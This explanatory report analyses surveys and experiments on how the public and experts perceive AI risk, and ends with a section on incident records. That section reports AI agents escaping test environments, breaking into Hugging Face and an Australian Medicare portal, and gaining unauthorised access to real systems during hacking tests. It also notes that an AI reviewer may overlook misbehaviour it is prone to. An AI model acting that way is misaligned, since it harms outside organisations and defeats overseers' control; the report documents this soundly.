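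Strong feelings about AI are mostly negative. In an Ipsos survey from October 2026, 17% of Americans called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. Democrats and Republicans also differ less in their worry about AI than in most of their opinions. In Pew's survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

People can worry about AI without wanting to get rid of it. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

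American attitudes also don't represent the world's. Kelley and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 10,000 people in eight countries and found that worry was common in the richer countries, while people in the developing ones were more often excited. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to how large the difference is now.

### Whether the September warnings raised concern

In September 2026 several people who build AI gave unusually strong warnings about it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced systems more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures,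 who thought a genuine loss of control "entirely possible" if nobody acted. OpenAI's agents had recently escaped their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

The theory of social amplification predicts that warnings like these would alarm the public, because they came from people with inside knowledge and an apparent interest in staying quiet. Polls from the following weeks do show widespread alarm. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 16 September 2026) reports a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk.

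But Americans were already worried before September. Pew published its figure of 52% on 16 September, in the middle of the warnings, but it had finished collecting answers on 28 June. When Pew first asked the question in 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one, and by June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. Pew changed the wording slightly in between, from "artificial intelligence computer programs" to "artificial intelligence", but that is unlikely to explain such a large shift.

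Chapman University's yearly survey of Americans' fears shows the same timing. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time. The news came out in October, but Chapman collected the data in the spring.

Concern may well have risen further after the warnings, but the figures above can't show this because they come from different questions. A pollster would need to have asked similar samples the same question before and after September. Quinnipiac's 55% in March and 73% in September, for instance, can't be compared, because the first is the share who expect more harm than good and the second is the share with any real concern about survival.

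### Risk to society and risk to oneself

The AI fears that rank highest in the Chapman survey are about institutions. Americans put AI "harming the political process" third among all their fears, just behind another world war, and AI hurting the economy seventh. AI replacing people at work and AI damaging personal relationships ranked lower but still in the top 25. People may think AI will harm society more than it will harm them, or they may find political and economic collapse more frightening than losing a job, whatever the cause. The second explanation is consistent with corrupt officials coming first in the survey every year.

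A better test is to ask the same people about the same development twice, once for themselves and once for society. The German group whose survey of attitudes appeared earlier did this in a second study, *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024). The two answers were so strongly correlated, among both experts and the public, that the group dropped the question about society from its analysis.

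This means that respondents rarely thought a development was dangerous for society but harmless for themselves. The two risks could still have seemed different in size. If people rate three developments at 20, 30 and 40 for themselves and at 40, 50 and 60 for society, the ratings are perfectly correlated, yet every development seems much worse for society. The size of any such difference matters for predicting behaviour, because a person who thinks AI is bad for the country but harmless to them has little reason to stop using it.

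In the Chapman data, people who use AI a lot worry about it less. The survey can't show whether using AI reassures people or whether people who like technology use AI more.

### Where experts and the public differ

Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 short scenarios. Some were ordinary, such as AI creating many jobs, and some were alarming, such as AI considering humans a threat. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios on how likely they were within ten years, how risky and how useful they would be, and whether they would be good or bad overall.

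The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, and viewed them more favourably. Brauner and colleagues estimated how much perceived risk and perceived benefit contributed to people's overall verdicts. Risk counted half as much as benefit for the public and a third as much for the experts.

A simplified formula shows why the weights matter:

overall verdict = benefit − weight × risk

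Suppose a member of the public and an expert both rate the benefit of some use of AI at 30 and its risk at 75. The member of the public weights risk at half as much as benefit, gets 30 − 37.5 = −7.5, and opposes the use. The expert weights risk at a third as much as benefit, gets 30 − 25 = +5, and welcomes it. They agree on the size of both the risk and the benefit, so this part of the disagreement between experts and the public is about how much risk is acceptable.

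Other surveys suggest that the groups differ more about benefits than about harms. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 AI researchers around the world in the summer of 2024 and compared their answers with a 2023 survey of the British public:

| | AI researchers | British public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
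| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

Despite this, the public and the researchers chose the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact. The researchers came from around the world and the public sample only from Britain, but researchers who worked in Britain did not differ much from the rest.

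Pew's comparison of the American public with 1,013 AI experts, which O'Donovan and colleagues also discuss, similarly found that the experts were more optimistic, most of all about medical care, the economy and education. But both groups wanted more regulation.

A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) helps explain how experts can be both optimistic and worried. The researchers sorted people by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. About 41% of the scientists saw a lot of both, compared with 21% of the public. Only 21% of the scientists were plainly positive, though that was more than the public's 4%.

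These studies consistently find that experts expect more benefit from AI than the public does, but the evidence that they see less risk is mixed. Experts saw less risk in Brauner's study, but the researchers in O'Donovan's study had much the same fears as the public. Many of the scientists in Bao's study saw high risks but thought them worth taking, or at least worth weighing against large benefits. Telling the public that AI is safe may therefore address only the smaller part of the gap between the two groups.

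### Whether people can tell AI systems apart

Most polls ask about AI in general, as if a driverless car and a spelling checker posed one risk. Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, asked about 48 particular systems. They wanted to know whether people's judgments matched those of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which sorts systems into three tiers:

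| Tier | What the law does | Example | Systems in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Bans them | Inferring students' emotions during class | 10 |
| High risk | Imposes mandatory requirements | Grading students' exams | 26 |
| Minimal risk | Encourages voluntary standards | Summarising books | 12 |

Lima and colleagues recruited 1,421 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States through a commercial survey company. Each participant read one-line descriptions of four systems chosen at random. They rated the risk each system posed to 13 things that European law protects, including their health, their personal data, equal treatment and democracy. The scale ran from 0 (no risk) to 6 (extreme risk), with 3 meaning moderate risk. Participants then chose whether each system should be banned, "regulated in some way" or left unregulated.

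Participants rated systems in all three tiers as moderately risky. The researchers reckoned that participants who agreed with the law would have rated the banned systems at around 6 and the minimal-risk ones between 0 and 2. The largest difference between the banned and minimal-risk tiers was 0.67 points, for the risk to personal liberty. For intellectual property, the difference was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most participants wanted regulation for the systems in every tier, and only about a quarter favoured banning even the least popular ones. The answers hardly differed among the four countries.

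Lima and colleagues offer two explanations. People may be unable to tell dangerous systems from harmless ones, in which case they need to learn more about AI. Or they may reject the idea behind the tiers and want minimum standards for every system, as some legal scholars do.

The first explanation is too strong. Participants rated the banned systems as riskier than the minimal-risk ones on 12 of the 13 questions, so on average they put the two tiers in the same order as the law. The difference was 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, which is more than half a standard deviation and what psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect. But participants distinguished the banned tier from the high-risk one on only three questions: liberty, democracy and freedom of expression.

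The design of the study probably also made the ratings more similar. A description such as "an AI system intended to be used to summarize books" leaves people to imagine who runs the system and what happens when it fails, and Lima and colleagues suspect that participants pictured several different applications. Someone who has no idea how a book summariser could affect their right to a fair trial may well choose the middle of the scale. Each participant also saw only four systems, whereas volunteers in the 1978 psychometric study had to compare all 30 hazards.

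The evidence that people reject the tiers is weaker still. Nobody described the tiers to the participants or asked what they thought of them. "Regulated in some way" was the middle option of three, and Pew's results show how attractive a middle option can be. That phrase could also mean anything from a warning label to a government licence, and the study did not mention what regulation might cost. Some independent support comes from a public consultation the European Commission held in 2020, in which 39% of citizens agreed with limiting mandatory requirements to high-risk systems, compared with 55% of businesses. But only 406 citizens took part, and because they chose to respond, they may have been unusually interested in AI.

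The most likely explanation is that people have a rough sense of which systems are more dangerous but cannot judge how much more dangerous from a one-line description. A study would separate the two explanations much better if it described each system in detail, had every participant rank a dozen of them, and stated the cost of each rule.

Even then, a mismatch with the AI Act would not prove that the public is wrong about the risk. Two legally trained researchers sorted the 48 systems into tiers by applying the text of the Act, and nobody measured how much harm the systems do.

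### How far experts can stand in for actual risk

A survey finding that experts worry less than the public does not by itself show that the public worries too much. That conclusion also requires the experts to be closer to the truth, and there are good reasons to be cautious about assuming they are.

Surveys of experts rarely have representative samples. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies, or about 4%. With so many replies, random error is tiny, but the people who answered may differ from those who did not. If researchers with a particular worry were half as likely to reply as everyone else, a worry shared by 7% of the profession would appear in under 4% of replies. Those researchers could equally be more likely to reply, in which case the survey would overstate how common the worry is.

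This problem is worse in smaller surveys. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) recruited 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts. Of the practitioners, 46% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, as did 83% of the public. Yet only 9% of the researchers in O'Donovan's survey thought that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. The questions differed and the surveys were about a year apart, but the two results give very different impressions of what experts believe.

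Experts' answers also depend on the question. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and coded the replies into about 50 categories. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparable, and the team took this as a corrective to its prominence in the media. But even the largest category, malicious use, had only 11%. Alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment were separate categories. Together with existential risk, they come to about 12%, or somewhat less if some replies were counted in more than one.

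The question was also about people's greatest worry, which is different from the size of a risk. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction in fifty years may still be more worried about the fraud they see every day. This may explain the contrast with a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Half answered 5% or more.

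Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined an invitation to take that survey. He thought many of the questions took the danger for granted, and some required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task. If others with his doubts also declined, the survey would have overestimated the profession's concern. As far as anyone knows, those who did answer gave their honest estimates.

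Professional interest may influence experts too. O'Donovan and colleagues found that industry researchers were more likely than university researchers to think the public worries too much about AI. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 31% of practitioners but only 4% of the public thought companies should be free to train AI on copyrighted work without consent, which would make many practitioners' jobs easier. But self-interest does not explain everything. In O'Donovan's survey, 43% of industry researchers wanted companies to obtain explicit permission for training data, compared with 47% of university researchers and 37% of the British public.

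Some of the people with the most to gain from AI are also among the most worried. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow development deliberately. The warning seems unlikely to be a way of advertising how powerful the companies' products are, because few companies would want to advertise that their products might escape their control. The statement is decent evidence that serious concern exists inside the companies, but it doesn't show how common that concern is, because only people who agreed signed it.

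Expertise in AI is also narrow. A researcher who designs image-recognition systems may know why they fail on blurred photographs but know no more than anyone else about elections, labour markets or how criminals choose their tools. National security experts have the opposite gap. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of those surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Their experience helps them judge what risk a country should tolerate, but gives them little special insight into how likely an AI system is to cause a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey.

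AI experts have predicted progress badly even in their own field. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in a difficult programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Results published soon after the survey closed suggested that this was a large underestimate. If experts underestimate how capable systems will become, they may also underestimate harms that grow with capability, such as cyberattacks. But they could overestimate the risks from AI mistakes, if more capable systems make fewer of them.

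O'Donovan's team accepts much of this. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* states that the value of the researchers' views lay "not in their predictive power" but in what they revealed about the concerns of people close to the technology. Experts deserve more trust on questions where they regularly find out whether they were right, such as how often a system they have tested gives a wrong answer. Nobody has had that kind of feedback on predictions about AI's long-term effects on society.

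The age of a survey also matters. The researchers in O'Donovan's survey answered in mid-2024, and AI systems have since become far more capable. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports an autumn 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. If those researchers are typical, the older surveys understate how close the profession now is to the 64% of Americans who think AI is developing too fast.

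Experts may have become more worried between 2024 and 2026, but the two surveys cannot establish this because their questions and respondents differed. A researcher can believe that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks and still want it to arrive more slowly. Support for a slowdown also depends on what people expect to happen otherwise. In September 2026, the American Treasury Secretary argued against a pause, saying China would not join one. A researcher who agreed with him might oppose a slowdown while thinking the danger very great.

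## Experiments on warnings and acceptable risk

Surveys can show how worried people are, but not what made them worried or how much risk they would accept. To find out, researchers have warned people about AI and measured whether their fears changed, or described a level of risk and asked whether it was acceptable. Reading a few headlines about extinction made people slightly more worried about it. People also wanted AI to be much safer than the human drivers it might replace, although the roads they use every day are far more dangerous than the level of risk they say they accept.

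### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction from AI draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, that presented AI as a possible catastrophe. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in content.

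Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The extinction headlines raised the rating for existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. This is the rise you would get if about one participant in four moved up by a point and nobody else moved. On a ten-point scale the rise was only 0.31, which could be due to chance given how many effects the study tested.

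If the critics were right, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of AI's present harms. These are the changes compared with the control group:

| Rating of present harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

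Five of the six changes are increases, though only the increase of 0.18 is clearly more than chance. The one decrease, of 0.42 in perceived impact, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the third experiment. The two impact estimates average to a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. The experiments therefore can't rule out a slight distraction, but they make a large one unlikely.

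Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two as about equal. People probably give any serious harm a high score, which leaves no room on the scale to rate human extinction above job losses or misinformation.

Ratings are also a weak test of the critics' claim, because participants can give all dangers a high score, while newspapers, legislatures and research funders must divide limited pages, time and money among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutions. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

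### Which messages people say would move them

A person can believe that AI might cause extinction and still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

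Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages from the set of 18, and the respondent picked the strongest and the weakest. A message scored about zero if people picked it as strongest and weakest equally often. Because respondents had to choose, they couldn't rate every message as important.

Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second, and existential risk last. Existential risk was worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, although respondents aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. The order of the middle themes is less certain because a single message could change a theme's average. Mental health scored badly mostly because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. The other two mental health messages together scored about zero.

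Another limitation of forced choices is that some theme must finish last even if all six would motivate people, so the results can't show whether the extinction messages would motivate almost nobody or nearly as many people as the messages about jobs. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they later signed anything. The team's focus groups give a reason to doubt that the winning theme, jobs, would lead to political action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

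Trippenbach and colleagues believe the danger of extinction is real and want regulation to reduce it, so they had no obvious motive to make that theme score badly, although they expected it to. They suggest it scored badly because people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay little attention to dangers they can't relate to their own lives, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI. Avoidance of death is the least convincing of the three, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind and scored better. Lack of personal connection fits the results well, because most people know someone who could lose a job and many have seen pictures of Hiroshima, but nobody has comparable experience of extinction caused by AI.

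These results are compatible with the headline experiments, which measured belief rather than motivation. The results may be out of date, because the team collected responses in October 2025, almost a year before the unusually strong warnings of September 2026.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured the effect of an event lasting about an hour, a stronger attempt at persuasion than a few headlines. Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk at Harvard in March 2026. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions.

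Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. About 180 people attended, and the mean estimate of the 89 who answered both times rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among them, 54 people chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Most of the ranges near the middle are 20 points wide, so the average shift is equivalent to about 28 people each moving up one range.

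Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Newcomers may have raised theirs because they were hearing good arguments for the first time, or because they knew too little to spot weak ones.

This audience was very different from the public. People who attend a weekday evening talk on why AI will kill everyone are already interested in the subject, and their average estimate was 50.5% before Soares spoke, compared with a mean of 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Someone who finds the idea silly would probably have stayed at home, so we can't tell from this event how such a person would respond. About half the audience is also missing from the comparison, and people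 who disliked the talk may have been less willing to fill in a second survey.

The study also had no control group, so it can't show how much of the shift came from the arguments. Some people may have changed their answer because they had spent an hour thinking about the question, and others because they felt pressure to agree with a speaker who was still in the room, though the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares could have separated these effects by randomly sending half of a group of volunteers to a lecture on something else and asking everyone again a month later. The result is modest evidence that an advocate can raise willing listeners' estimates for at least a few minutes.

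### How much safer than a human driver

Changing people's estimate of a risk does not determine how much of it they will accept. Researchers have studied acceptable risk most closely for self-driving cars, where human drivers are an obvious benchmark. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China and concluded that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and got a similar answer.

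No participant named that figure. The researchers randomly assigned each person to think about either human-driven or self-driving cars, so nobody compared the two. Everyone read statistics on road deaths, then rated eight possible annual death rates, from one person in 1,000 to one in ten million. The options for each rate were "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept".

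The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance, worked out what share of each group accepted each rate, and fitted a line to the results. These are the lines for South Korea, where *risk* is a person's yearly chance of dying on the road and ln is the natural logarithm:

human-driven: share who accept = −0.891 − 0.121 × ln(risk)

self-driving: share who accept = −0.752 − 0.096 × ln(risk)

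They then used the lines in reverse. If the share is set at 0.5, the first line gives about 10 deaths per million people a year and the second about 2.2. Half of the Koreans would therefore accept 10 deaths per million from human drivers but only 2.2 from self-driving cars, a ratio of 4.6. The ratio changes with the share of people who have to be satisfied:

| Share who accept the risk | Korea: human-driven, deaths per million | Korea: self-driving, deaths per million | Ratio in Korea | Ratio in China |
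|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53 | 18 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 10 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.098 | 8.7 | 6.4 |

The ratios summarized as "four to five times" range from three to almost nine. A government that wanted the support of only half the population would need a much less demanding standard than one that wanted nearly everyone to agree. The average ratio for injuries was 4.0 in Korea and 2.4 in China. The interviewers found participants in parks, shopping malls and bus stations, so the samples don't represent either country. But random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the participants explain the difference in results between the two kinds of car.

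### Fear and distrust have different effects

Liu and colleagues next asked why people hold self-driving cars to a stricter standard. They told 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride, either with a human driver or in a self-driving car, and said that the driver or car had the average safety of all human drivers. They repeated this with 273 Korean students in a second study. In both countries, the students feared the self-driving car more, trusted it less and found its risk less acceptable, although the stated safety was the same.

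The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups is explained by a third factor, such as fear. Lower trust accounted for a significant part of the lower acceptance of risk in both countries, but fear did not, even though the self-driving car raised fear by more than two points on a ten-point scale. Fear mattered more when the Korean students said whether they would be willing to ride. It accounted for a drop of 1.19 points in willingness, compared with 0.39 for lower trust. This suggests that people can accept a risk as reasonable and still be too afraid to take it.

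This is weaker evidence than the random assignment might suggest, because the researchers assigned the type of car but not how much participants trusted it. A general dislike of machines could reduce both trust and acceptance even if neither affected the other.

The importance of trust also raises a doubt about what the study measured. The students rated how much they trusted the car's driving just after reading that it drove as safely as an average person. A low rating may mean that they didn't believe the statement. Those students would be reacting to a car they thought was more dangerous, not applying a stricter standard to self-driving cars, and good crash data might reassure them. Crash data alone would not be enough for students who believed the statement and still wanted a safer car.

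In a final study, the researchers told 120 Koreans that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver. They accepted the risk almost exactly as much as the earlier group who had imagined a human driver (4.61 against 4.62 out of 10), and their trust was about the same, but they were still more afraid. This result supports the estimate of four to five times, but the researchers did not test a taxi that was three or ten times as safe, so the exact multiple remains uncertain.

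### An aviation standard for AI

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), in which 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The survey also found that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority supported even a 50-year delay, which is longer than many of the respondents would live.

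The 94% is less informative than it looks, since few people would say they want a technology to be less safe than flying if they had to give up nothing for safety. By contrast, the Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that regulators of aviation, nuclear energy, food and medicines commonly weigh a technology's benefits against its risk of harm. In an online discussion of SARA's 2024 round, *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, one of the researchers said they did not know whether the answers would have changed if the questions had made such trade-offs more prominent.

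The question about delay is better because it involves a tradeoff, though a vague one. Ten years without advanced AI might delay a cure for a relative's illness, or make little difference to someone's life. Another SARA question used specific benefits, and half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

If the other half would accept that bargain, at least 44% of the sample both demanded aviation-level safety and accepted a 1% risk of catastrophe, which is hundreds of times greater than an aviation standard would allow. The two answers may be consistent, since people can reasonably accept more risk for an enormous benefit than for a slightly better search engine. But aviation-level safety would then not be a fixed limit on the risk they will tolerate.

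### Where the 4,000-fold figure comes from

Noetel compares the aviation standard with expert forecasts and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. His article gives the main inputs but not the calculation. He puts deaths in commercial aviation at about 150 a year, so a risk 4,000 times as large would mean 600,000 deaths a year. This matches his comparison to five Dreamliners crashing every day, assuming each carries about 330 people.

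The figure of 600,000 deaths is an expected value, and the deaths may never happen. Noetel says expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Forecasters usually define a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people. At the low end, a 2% chance of losing 800 million people gives 16 million expected deaths, or about 213,000 a year over 75 years. That is 1,400 times the annual toll from aviation.

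To reach 4,000, some of the imagined catastrophes must kill far more than a tenth of humanity. The table shows which assumptions would produce Noetel's figures, with a world population of eight billion. The first row is a more optimistic forecast for comparison:

| Chance by 2100 of losing a tenth of humanity | Chance of losing everyone | Expected deaths a year | Multiple of aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
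| 0.2% | 0 | 21,000 | 140 |
| 2% | 0 | 213,000 | 1,400 |
| 1.6% | 0.4% | 597,000 | 4,000 |
| 8.7% | 3.3% | 4.4 million | 30,000 |

The last row matches the figure of 30,000 that Noetel attributes to AI experts. In the row that gives 4,000, more than two thirds of the expected deaths come from the 0.4% chance of extinction. If forecasters lowered that chance to 0.04% and left the total chance of catastrophe at 2%, the multiple would fall to about 1,700. No record or test can show whether 0.4% or 0.04% is closer to the truth. Forecasters also revise such numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a new round of forecasts from May and June 2026.

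The aviation figure is uncertain too, because one or two large crashes can double a year's deaths. BriefGlance's *Crowded Skies* cites Aviation Safety Network data showing 268 deaths in airliner accidents in 2024 and more than 400 among passengers and crew in 2025. Replacing Noetel's 150 with the 2025 toll would lower the multiple from 4,000 to about 1,500.

The comparison between AI and flying also depends on how risk is measured. An expected 600,000 deaths a year among eight billion people is a yearly risk of about 1 in 13,000 per person. Noetel puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million. Someone who takes ten flights a year would therefore face about 225 times as much risk from AI as from flying, not 4,000 times.

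Noetel's claim that the forecasts imply far more risk than aviation is better supported. Even if the forecasts were a thousand times too high, AI would still be four times as risky as flying on his measure. To match aviation, the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2100 would have to be about 1 in 70,000, and few people who study the question would claim to know that it is so low. But he goes too far in describing the plane crashes as the level of risk Australians "currently face". A forecast for the rest of the century does not show how much of the risk falls in this year, and the forecasters may expect most of it to come from systems not yet built.

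### What people say they accept and what they do

The self-driving studies suggest that none of these answers should be taken literally, because participants kept using roads that were far deadlier than many of them said they would accept. Half of the Korean participants would accept 10 road deaths per million people a year from human drivers, but the actual rate at the time was about 85. In China, half would accept 2.1 deaths per million, while the World Health Organization's estimate of the actual rate was 188, about 90 times as many.

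One explanation is that people state impossibly strict standards when an interviewer asks and disregard them when they need to travel. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of judging very small probabilities may also have distorted the answers. But the actual death rate isn't necessarily the rate people accept. A commuter with no train to take has to use the roads, and may sincerely think that too many people die on them. Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from accident statistics had the same weakness.

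The comparison between human-driven and self-driving cars is more trustworthy than either death rate, since people in both groups probably exaggerated their standards in similar ways. It is still a poor basis for a legal rule. Liu and colleagues point out that requiring self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers could block cars that would already save many lives.

How well a hypothetical answer predicts a real one also depends on who makes the decision. A traveller who chooses a safer taxi immediately faces a longer wait or a higher fare, and may become less cautious as a result. Nobody can personally delay advanced AI by ten years. The closest most people will come to that choice is a vote, which is about as small a personal burden as answering a survey. SARA's 80% may therefore be a fair guide to how Australians would first react to such a proposal. Support would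 probably fall once opponents began to describe the delay's drawbacks.

None of the participants in the Chinese and Korean studies could have had much experience of driverless cars, and Liu and colleagues suggested giving people a ride before asking them again. If passengers who know the crash record still want a car five times as safe as a human driver, they probably do hold the stricter standard.

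## How dangerous AI systems are by record, test and forecast

Whether people worry too much about AI depends on which danger they have in mind, because researchers have measured some dangers much better than others. Studies of employment have found only limited job losses so far. AI systems can break into a well-secured computer network in tests, but the tests can't measure how often criminals will use AI to do this. An AI catastrophe has never happened, so researchers can't calculate a rate from past cases, and the best-known forecasts of one differ by a factor of about six.

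### What incident records count

The two main public collections of AI incidents depend on the news. Anyone can send a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. They accept alleged harms and near misses as well as proven harms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to scan news articles and group those about the same event. The software labels an event an incident if AI contributed to harm and a hazard if it could have.

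Both collections give each event one entry regardless of size, so a fraud with 10,000 victims counts the same as a chatbot insulting one customer. Neither records people's exposure to AI systems, so they can't be used to calculate incident rates.

AI companies' logs of what their systems did are another kind of record. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Journalists would probably never have discovered many of these. Such cases can also take months to come to light. In June one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). However, OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and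 calculating how often its agents misbehave would also require knowing how many tasks they performed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which the company's Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real system, and later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other incidents as serious.

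The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, had meanwhile seen something similar in its own tests. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left the internet on. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These figures give three very different rates:

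| Transcripts examined | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| British test with the internet on | 9 in 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's hacking tests that might have reached the internet | 3 in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's widest scan | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The first rate is about 25 million times the last. Most of that difference probably comes from the choice of transcripts, since a model without internet access can't break into anything online. The British figure is the best evidence of what a model does when it has the opportunity, but it covers only one model in one exercise, with the safeguards off. With only 43 runs, the 95% interval for that exercise is roughly 11% to 35%. In the widest scan, Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had flagged, and Claude may overlook the kinds of misbehaviour it is prone to.

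None of the three rates applies to ordinary use, such as an agent booking travel. Pollsters rarely ask about misbehaving agents in particular, but roughly eight in ten Americans want the government to keep AI under human control.

### Cyberattacks

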